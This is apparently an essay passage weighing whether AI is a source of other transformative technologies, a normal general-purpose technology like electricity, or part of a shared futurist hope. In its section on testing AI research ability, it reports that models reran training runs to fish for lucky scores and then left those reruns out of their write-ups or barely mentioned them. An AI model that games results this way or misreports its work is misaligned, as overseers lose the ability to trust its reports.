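Karnofsky also put AI first, but on more modest grounds. He was choosing causes for a philanthropist, so he asked which developments might change the whole world within about 20 years of 2016. Besides the advances in biology and manufacturing already mentioned, he considered very cheap, clean energy, and a social science good enough to redesign institutions and change how people live. He also considered global catastrophes, especially pandemics and extreme climate change, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or cultural values. He thought none of these was much more likely in that period than transformative AI, except pandemics and perhaps the geopolitical or cultural shifts. He gives no reason for leaving out space travel.

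He thought AI had an unusual combination of three features. The field was moving quickly and had produced striking results. That progress might plausibly continue, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) being enough. And nobody could point to a definite obstacle. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where researchers could already name several difficult steps, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulatory delays. Life extension has the same kind of problem, since showing that a treatment lengthens human life requires waiting for people to age.

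All three features concern how likely AI is and how soon it might come, not how much it would change compared with the end of ageing or a new way of making things. Karnofsky treats AI as a source for a separate reason. He believed that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could lead to unexpectedly fast progress on almost any of the other developments, and perhaps on several at once. He does not suggest this about any other item on his list.

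This claim is weaker than Bostrom's and easier to defend. It requires neither superintelligence nor molecular manufacturing, and it would hold even if AI only helped biologists find treatments sooner. It also covers harmful outcomes, because the list includes pandemics, and AI that sped up biology might make an engineered pandemic more likely.

Karnofsky admits that his evidence for the comparison was thin. His view of AI came largely from undocumented conversations, especially with three young researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He had not looked into many of the rival developments to his own satisfaction. Progress since 2016 has borne out his optimism about AI, but it can't show that he was right to rank the others lower.

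### A loop that could speed up or slow down

AI could be a source of other technologies without improving itself. A million copies of a program only as good as a competent chemist could do a great deal of chemistry. But Good, Vinge and Bostrom all expected much more because of the intelligence explosion, in which each round of self-improvement makes the next one faster.

Whether this happens depends on how much an AI gains each time it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question about returns on reinvestment and calls for researchers to work out those returns formally.

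Bostrom gave a simple formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

dI/dt = D / R

Here I is intelligence, D is the quality-weighted effort and R is the difficulty, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so that D rises in proportion to I. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year, with no explosion. If the difficulty falls as the AI gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. When R is proportional to 1/I, for example, the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date, so something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips or energy, would have to stop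 the growth.

A loop in which AI helps to build better AI is therefore not enough for an explosion, because progress could still slow down if the easy improvements ran out first. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. Its main example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024 a new training method called Muon, which came from original research by people, cut the time by 21 percent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. AI has found impressive improvements too, including one that made a piece of code used in protein prediction over 15 percent faster than the best human versions. But the experts who set that task judged the AI's strategy similar to the best human ones, only better executed. If AI can find only shallow improvements, it will bring a burst of progress and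 then a slowdown.

### Hanson's and Davis's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a loop of this kind was new. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he pointed out that people have always used tools to improve other tools, often in circles. Better steel makes better machine tools, which help to make better steel. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool asking investors to fund a set of tools that would improve one another in private until the company could take over the world. He argued that any sensible investor would demand very good evidence, because such bursts of mutual improvement usually fizzle out. He thought that no more than three in history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He wanted similar evidence from anyone who expected one AI project to race ahead of everyone else.

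Yudkowsky replied that in the earlier loops, better tools helped engineers but did not improve their brains. With AI, the gains would go back into improving the system that does the thinking. This difference answers the objection that AI is just one more tool. It leaves open how large the returns would be, because the problems left for a better designer may also be harder.

Hanson's objection weakens the case for a sudden takeover more than the case for AI as a source of the other technologies. He expected that machines able to replace human workers could make the economy grow far faster. If he was right, AI might still lead to molecular manufacturing and longer lives, but through thousands of firms and laboratories trading with one another rather than through a single machine in charge.

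In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Speed and memory can be measured that way, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis observed that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

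That is a good argument against the claim that a faster mind is a different kind of mind, but it matters less here because people mostly hope AI will save time in science. If AI cut a research programme from 300 years to 30, whether the AI was more intelligent or only faster would make little difference to patients.

Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis answers that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, yet it has not reshaped the world. A superintelligence might compare to people as a person does to a mouse, but it might instead compare as an elephant does to a mouse.

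The discussion of this passage in *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, suggests one reply. One participant asked whether human power came from general intelligence or from the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. Another noted that people 20,000 years ago had nearly the same brains as people today but could do very little by comparison. A third objected that even Stone Age humans had spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. If human power came from culture, Davis is right that a larger brain is not enough. But AI is very well suited to passing on knowledge, because every copy of a program starts with everything the original had learned, while each human child has to learn from the beginning.

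Davis also complained that Bostrom makes superintelligence virtually omnipotent. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom never claims this and never describes intelligence as infinite. The reply is fair about Bostrom's wording, but he did write in 2003 that it was hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve". Most of the disagreement is about whether AI would solve such problems or only help. If an AI only helped to solve ageing, it would not be the sole source of long life, because it would share the credit with the doctors who ran the trials and the volunteers who took part.

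### Testing whether AI can improve AI

Researchers can now test parts of the loop, which for decades people could only argue about. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project and invent a better way to train AI. For the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Its human inventors had published it too recently for two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to have seen it.

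Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one specialised chip running for 3,000 hours, and no internet access. It had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. The researchers then compared the models' gains with those from SDPO.

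Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared scores after similar training time and counted only changes that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

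Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their own records show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If a self-improving AI can't tell real progress from luck, or won't report the difference, people have to check each round of improvement before the next can safely build on it.

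The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the test measured how well they could implement a known idea. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that the idea was hard to implement as well as to think of.

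The test was narrow, with one target technique and only a few models, and most human researchers would also struggle to match a particular published advance on demand. But a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete to train a small language model in fewer steps, again without the internet. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. No model found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. However, Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, did far better than the rest.

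Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but they find that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast progress on the skills involved. A failure in October 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028.

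AI already does much of the work of developing AI, though people still direct it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol handled the smaller model's post-training after a fairly vague instruction. It also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but thought this might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours a person works. As recently as June, the agents had done less work than the people.

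Those figures measure how much work the agents do, and they don't show that research is going three or four times as fast. According to Help Net Security, a shortage of computing power and tasks that remain difficult to automate could hold the loop back. Even if AI reduced four fifths of a 100-day project to no time, people would still need 20 days for the rest, so the project would go only five times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over the remaining fifth, which may well include the kind of invention that Sol and Fable 5 failed at.

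## The case that AI belongs with electricity and the internet

Economists tend to compare AI with steam power, electricity and the computer, not with molecular assemblers or space colonies. Those inventions changed almost every industry, but only after firms had spent decades finding uses for them and reorganising. If AI is like them, it could change the world a great deal, but gradually.

### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

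*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity spread to factories, offices and homes, became cheaper and more dependable, and led to inventions such as the refrigerator and the radio.

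The further inventions also encourage improvements in the original technology. Better motors give toolmakers a reason to design electric tools, and a bigger market for tools gives engineers a reason to improve motors. But neither group collects the full benefit of its own work, because some of it goes to the other, so both may invest too little or wait for the other to move first.

In 2026, AI has all three marks. About a quarter of US businesses use it, models keep getting better, and people have built new tools on it, such as coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Wide use is the weakest of the three, since most businesses still don't use AI.

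Space travel mostly fails the test, because few industries have any reason to send people into orbit. Satellites come closer, since farmers, shipping companies and phone networks rely on them and reusable rockets have made them cheaper to launch. But O'Neill and Leary had in mind people living in space, not satellites.

Modest life extension keeps improving, and people in every occupation benefit from it, but as patients. A bank doesn't use a heart drug to make loans or develop new kinds of loan. Molecular manufacturing has none of the three marks because nobody can do it yet. If Drexler's desktop factories worked, they would have all three, since they could make almost any product, including better factories.

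Of the four technologies, only AI clearly passes the test of spreading widely through the economy today, which is a good reason to list it with electricity instead. This doesn't mean the other three would matter less, since a treatment that ended ageing might fail the test and still matter more to most people than electricity did.

General-purpose technologies also tend to have longer-lasting effects than other inventions. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI, which produces text and images, is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading, but the effect faded once most people had one. If such an invention adds 10 percent to output over ten years, growth is about one percentage point higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate. The dynamo, a general-purpose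 technology, had longer-lasting effects because it kept prompting new inventions. The microscope did too, because it gave scientists a new way to make discoveries. According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention.

### "Normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case for grouping AI with electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word does not mean minor, though many readers have taken it that way. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan called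 AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. Karnofsky's definition sets no time limit, so AI could meet it and still be normal in their sense.

They divide the path from a new method to its effects into stages. In software, a laboratory first trains a language model, and a company then builds it into a coding agent. Programmers try the agent and learn when to trust it. The industry reorganizes last, and this stage is the slowest. Narayanan speculates that firms might have AI write their own programs instead of buying ones that millions of people share. In July 2026 he thought this final stage had not really begun, even in software.

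Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan pairs models with benchmarks, products with studies of how much people gain from using them, early adoption with surveys, and the final stage with economic statistics. AI can pass the bar exam, but that doesn't show it can do a lawyer's daily work, which is different from answering exam questions.

Unreliability is one obstacle to turning a good model into a useful product. If an agent with 70 percent accuracy always succeeded at the same 70 percent of tasks, a firm could hand those tasks over to it. If it instead failed unpredictably at any task three times in ten, the firm would have to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

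Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced steam power with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, so they could lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training workers. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, from the economist Brad DeLong's newsletter, cites a similar figure from Paul David's study of American manufacturing, where factories needed nearly half a century to take full advantage of the dynamo, which dates from the 1870s.

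Steam was also slow to pay off. The IMF article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference. Computing later paid off faster than steam.

This history supports expecting a delay, but it isn't enough to predict how long the delay will be for AI. A factory owner might have needed a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a firm can use AI over the internet from the computers it already has. But a hospital that wants to hand decisions to AI may have to wait for new laws, and better software won't make those laws pass sooner.

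### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against planning around superintelligence, a concept they call incoherent as people usually conceive it. They argue that human ability depends less on biology than on learning and tools, and that AI is one more tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. On this view, the important question is whether AI acting alone can outperform people who are using AI.

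Narayanan and Kapoor add that greater intelligence would help little with many tasks. Chess rewards huge amounts of calculation, so computers pulled far ahead of people. But no intelligence could predict the exact weather a year from now, because tiny differences in today's air grow into completely different weather. Clinical trials also limit medical research, because they often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that improving its own design would make an AI superintelligent.

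The point about tools is right about the past, but every earlier tool needed a person to operate it. If AI alone could do as well as a person working with AI, the person would add nothing, and calling AI a tool would be little comfort. Weather forecasting has real limits, but nobody knows how many other tasks are like it. Clinical trials, by contrast, limit how fast AI could deliver a treatment, not how good the treatment could be.

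One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests of their view has gone against them. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they repeated a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues then found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, but the result suggests that people were further from the limit of persuasive ability than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

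Narayanan also said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. Four months later, an AI guided by a mathematician found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician's role partly fits the view of AI as a powerful tool in a person's hands, but the proof makes confident claims about what AI can't do harder to defend.

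### How far AI has spread by 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10 percent. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure, so the older and newer numbers can't be read as one trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the newer measure at 17.3 percent in November 2025 and 24.6 percent by early October 2026. Willison's chart shows 40.7 percent for businesses with at least 250 employees.

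A business counts as an AI user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or one employee has drafted a letter with a chatbot. Surveys of individuals show how much use varies. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69 percent of their firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity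 at their own firm over the previous three years.

The Census Bureau's results on jobs are similar. In its survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The figures fit that description, although surveys covering the past six months or three years mostly reflect what older models could do.

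Software is a more demanding test, because programmers took up AI quickly and few regulations restrict them. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software.

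As in AI research, the work left to people limits the gain. Narayanan estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI eliminated that third, a team could finish 50 percent more projects in the same time. A gain of 30 percent is already more than half of that maximum.

AI has still affected jobs in software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that the number of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Layoffs are a poor measure of this effect, because firms can hire fewer people instead. New York requires companies that announce mass layoffs to report whether AI played a part, and by late May 2026 only one had reported that it did, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers.

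### Where electricity may be a poor guide

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's diffusion depends on how much people use it and for what, not just on how many have access to it. They are replying to enthusiasts who treat AI's more than one billion users as evidence that it is spreading unlike any earlier technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan's slides also compare an early estimate that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI with the share of work hours that involved it, between 0.5 and 3.5 percent.

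This is a good answer to anyone who counts users, but the number of users still matters. Electricity companies had to build power stations and string wires before most people could use a motor. AI has largely skipped that step. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly. Firms still have to reorganise, though, and that was the slowest part of electrifying factories.

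AI might also do the reorganising itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign its factory, but an AI agent could plan a new way of working, write the software to connect it with a firm's old systems, and train the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If AI still can't do a task, theahura suggests, developers could pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

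Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many delays don't come from a lack of ability. Someone has to be accountable when a product fails, and laws and professional norms can keep that responsibility with humans. This is partly advice, as they acknowledge, and firms may not take it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision could lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't. A new company designed around AI would have no old way of working to change. Competition would have less effect in medicine or law, where regulators can forbid the cheaper method.

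The comparison is weakest in research. Electricity powered laboratories, but it didn't propose experiments or design better dynamos. AI already does some of both, and if it took over AI research, its abilities could improve much faster than any earlier technology did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has to learn from real-world use with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Slow adoption would also slow invention if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but not if AI can learn most of what it needs in the laboratory.

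Their team has begun to test this by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved but not yet published, and having the original researchers judge the results. In the first two cases, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found that the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their August 2026 essay on these cases *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and, like Epoch AI's experiment, they tested only the models available at the time. Narayanan defends the framework only "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and the guide acknowledges that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens.

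Some critics accept the slow timetable but still reject the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035, but objects that they infer from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. That inference fails, because the agricultural revolution was extremely slow and still a complete break with the way people had lived before. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" more narrowly, to mean that people should study and govern AI as they do other powerful technologies, which is compatible with very large effects.

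Slow diffusion also offers little protection from people who want to do harm. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI's effects on work have been slow so far, but argues that its dangers are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do and on what governments do to prepare, questions that the history of electric factories doesn't help answer.

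### Evidence that would favour each side

How long organisations take to rebuild themselves around AI once it can do a kind of work is better evidence in this dispute than new models or adoption surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to advance much faster than its effects, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't count against them. A critic who expects firms to change little until AI can do nearly a whole job can also accept today's modest adoption figures.

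This should become clear first in software. If coding agents keep improving while teams release only slightly more than they do now, the delay probably lies in people and organisations, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. If releases begin to catch up with the eightfold rise in code, or firms with hardly any staff displace established ones within a few years, AI must be making many of the decisions and doing much of the delivery, as well as writing code. In that case, forty years would be a poor estimate for other industries.

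Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent and cut employment by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. These forecasts allow a rougher check. Results near them in 2029 would look like ordinary diffusion, but productivity gains several times as large would not.

The comparison with electricity would face its hardest test if AI took over most AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that even then, trials, laws and habits would keep the rest of the economy close to its old pace. If drug development and manufacturing instead sped up severalfold within a few years, the comparison would have failed.

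## The case that the grouping reflects a shared hope, not shared facts

Some critics argue that AI, long life, abundance and space settlement are grouped together because the same people want all of them, and that wanting them makes each seem more likely than the evidence warrants. These critics start with the people who believe in the technologies, while Drexler, Bostrom, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue from what the technologies can do.

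The argument combines a claim about who believes in these technologies, and why, with a claim about whether the technologies will work. Historical research and a reading of the manifestos can settle much of the first claim, but the second depends on physics, biology and engineering.

### Carrico's "super" goals

Dale Carrico, who has taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, knew transhumanism firsthand. He was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies from 2004 to 2008, and the World Transhumanist Association thanked him for proofreading half of its introductory guide.

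In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched three traditional attributes of God with goals that futurists pursue: omniscience with superintelligence, omnipotence with superlongevity, and omnibenevolence with superabundance. He also matched each goal with something people already do: superintelligence with building up well-supported knowledge, superlongevity with healthcare that patients freely choose, and superabundance with the common wealth of a society.

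In Carrico's account, each goal is exciting because it resembles a divine attribute and seems sensible because it is associated with an ordinary activity. Superlongevity is thrilling because it resembles immortality, and it sounds reasonable because medicine does cure diseases. But a successful heart operation is hardly evidence that anyone can end ageing. People who don't notice that they have moved from the modest form of a technology to the radical one can end up believing more than the evidence supports.

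In a later article, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), Carrico listed nanotechnology under superabundance, so the three goals cover AI, life extension and molecular manufacturing, but not space travel. Omnipresence, another traditional attribute of God, might have suited space travel, but Carrico doesn't use it. He only briefly mentions people who expect warp drives.

The other matches are loose too, since a very long life doesn't make someone all-powerful and abundance doesn't make them good. In another version, *A Superlative Schema* (2007), Carrico replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", a general increase in human powers that often amounts to longer life. Some transhumanists have a different trio. *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS* puts happiness where Carrico has abundance, and compares a future without predators to the peaceable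 kingdom in the Book of Isaiah. It also leaves out space travel. The religious parallel captures the tone of this writing, but it doesn't explain why futurists chose these particular technologies.

Carrico also makes a better argument against the grouping in his 2013 article, one that doesn't depend on religion. He argues that there are only particular tools and techniques, not technology in general, and that at any moment some lines of research are speeding up while others slow down, stall or disappear. If he is right, fast progress in computing doesn't imply that spacecraft or medicine will keep pace. Drexler's own comparison of microelectronics with cars and aircraft supports him.

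### What Carrico's readers answered

Carrico wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology", but some of his readers thought it had to be. On Carrico's blog, a commenter called Utilitarian granted that some of the motives behind belief in a coming superintelligence resemble religious ones. But the commenter argued that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want to get well, and studying that wish would never reveal which treatment works. "Analysis of substance seems unavoidable", the commenter concluded.

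Another reader objected that people inside the movement could not carry out such an analysis impartially. That is a fair worry, but it is a reason to ask outsiders rather than drop the question. Utilitarian sensibly suggested a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those done with climate scientists.

Carrico refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates showed that they knew what "intelligent" meant. Yet in the same exchange he said that advanced AI evolving from computer viruses and people building it on purpose were both "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was pointless. That is a forecast about technology, and nothing in his study of futurists' motives supports it. The forecast also looks worse now, because people have since deliberately built AI that is not superintelligent but can do much of a programmer's work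 and help to prove famous conjectures.

An anonymous commenter on the other version of the schema gave a practical reason why feasibility matters. A health service might have to choose between preventing deaths among five-year-olds and among fifty-year-olds. If today's children, but not today's fifty-year-olds, might live to see ageing ended, the case for saving the children is stronger. Even a 1 percent chance of 1,000 extra years would add ten years to a child's expected life. Carrico replied that he had nothing against models or foresight, so long as they grew out of present problems and reflected the variety of people affected. But someone would still have to judge whether the chance is 1 percent or practically zero.

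The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov, by contrast, accepted the description. In a 2009 post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*, he called the three goals "a perfect summary of what we want and need". The post describes a separate route to each. Researchers would achieve superlongevity by finding the mechanisms of ageing and countering them at the molecular level faster than they do damage. Superintelligence would come from building a mind smarter than humans in every domain, which might take decades or longer. Engineers would create superabundance by building programmable machines that copy themselves from cheap materials.

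Anissimov's three routes are a good answer to the charge that the goals are only religious longings, since scientists could try each one and fail. But in giving this answer, Anissimov concedes much of what Carrico says about the grouping, because the routes have little in common except that people want the results. None of the three routes justifies Anissimov's claim that success is "seemingly inevitable" provided civilisation continues to progress.

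### Becker's ideology of technological salvation

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker discusses entrepreneurs' and thinkers' plans for space together with their claims about AI and their hopes of ending ageing and death. According to Undark's *Book Review*, the many people he takes on include Elon Musk, who has suggested that a million people may live on Mars by 2050, and Jeff Bezos, who would love to see a trillion people in the solar system.

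Becker calls the shared outlook the "ideology of technological salvation". *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, by Torres, quotes Becker's summary of its promise: "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." In this vision, humanity then spreads across the cosmos, limits on growth and energy disappear, and AI lengthens human lives enormously. The technologies form a sequence, with AI first. Becker describes something very close to Bostrom's 2003 argument, but characterises it as an article of faith.

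His account also suggests why space belongs in the group. People who want endless growth will eventually need more than one planet. Becker replies that growth has to end at some point. If energy use keeps growing at its present rate, he calculates, people will be using the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years, and that of every star in the Milky Way a little more than a millennium later. This argument rests on facts about the world, so it doesn't depend on the motives of the billionaires in the book. It counts against endless growth, but not against a modest space settlement or a drug that slows ageing.

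Other parts of the book are about motives. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz told Becker that talk of "backing up" humanity on another planet is a way of avoiding responsibility for this one. That may be true of some people, but whether a settlement would work as a backup depends on whether it could survive without Earth, not on its founders' motives.

Becker does have physical objections to living on Mars, which bear directly on whether settlement is possible. The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025) accepts that the difficulties are severe but objects that Becker confuses what people can't do now with what they can never do. The reviewer compares settling Mars today to trying to build an F-35 fighter in 1925. That comparison is fair only if engineering can remove the obstacles, since people built the F-35 partly because it was physically possible.

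According to the same review, Becker writes that he grew up on *Star Trek* and once believed that going to space would solve many or all of the problems on Earth, "But then I grew up". Dismissing his scepticism as disappointment would be no better an argument than dismissing Musk's optimism as escapism.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now criticise, have written the most detailed account of who holds these beliefs. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought:

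- transhumanism, which favours using technology to transform human beings
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which emphasises the intelligence explosion
- cosmism, which adds the settlement and redesign of the universe
- rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good on the basis of evidence
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

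In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because naming every school each time made early drafts unmanageable. Bostrom alone had links to nearly all of them. According to Torres, the schools all look forward to people becoming digital and immortal, greatly increasing their intelligence, and settling space. Nanotechnology comes up mainly as a means of altering the body, so molecular manufacturing is a minor part of this version of the grouping.

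Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to the summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement persist among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that they do not claim everyone who works on AGI shares these views.

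If they are right, that matters for deciding who should control AI and whom it should serve, but not for whether AGI is possible. Francis Galton founded eugenics, but the statistics of correlation he developed work just as well for his opponents.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, that a system meant to do everything is unsafe because it has no defined scope. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays on a set of X-rays, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do anything. This is a serious objection, and it would hold even if AGI had no connection to eugenics.

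The account explains much of the history. In the later defence of the acronym, Torres calls it "a term of intellectual history" and points out that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. They founded the Singularity Summit with the investor Peter Thiel. According to Torres, this conference helped the AI company DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. The shared hope thus attracted money as well as believers, and because some of that money went into building AI, the hope may have made one of the four technologies more likely to arrive.

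The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will help determine the future, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both take voting and free speech for granted.

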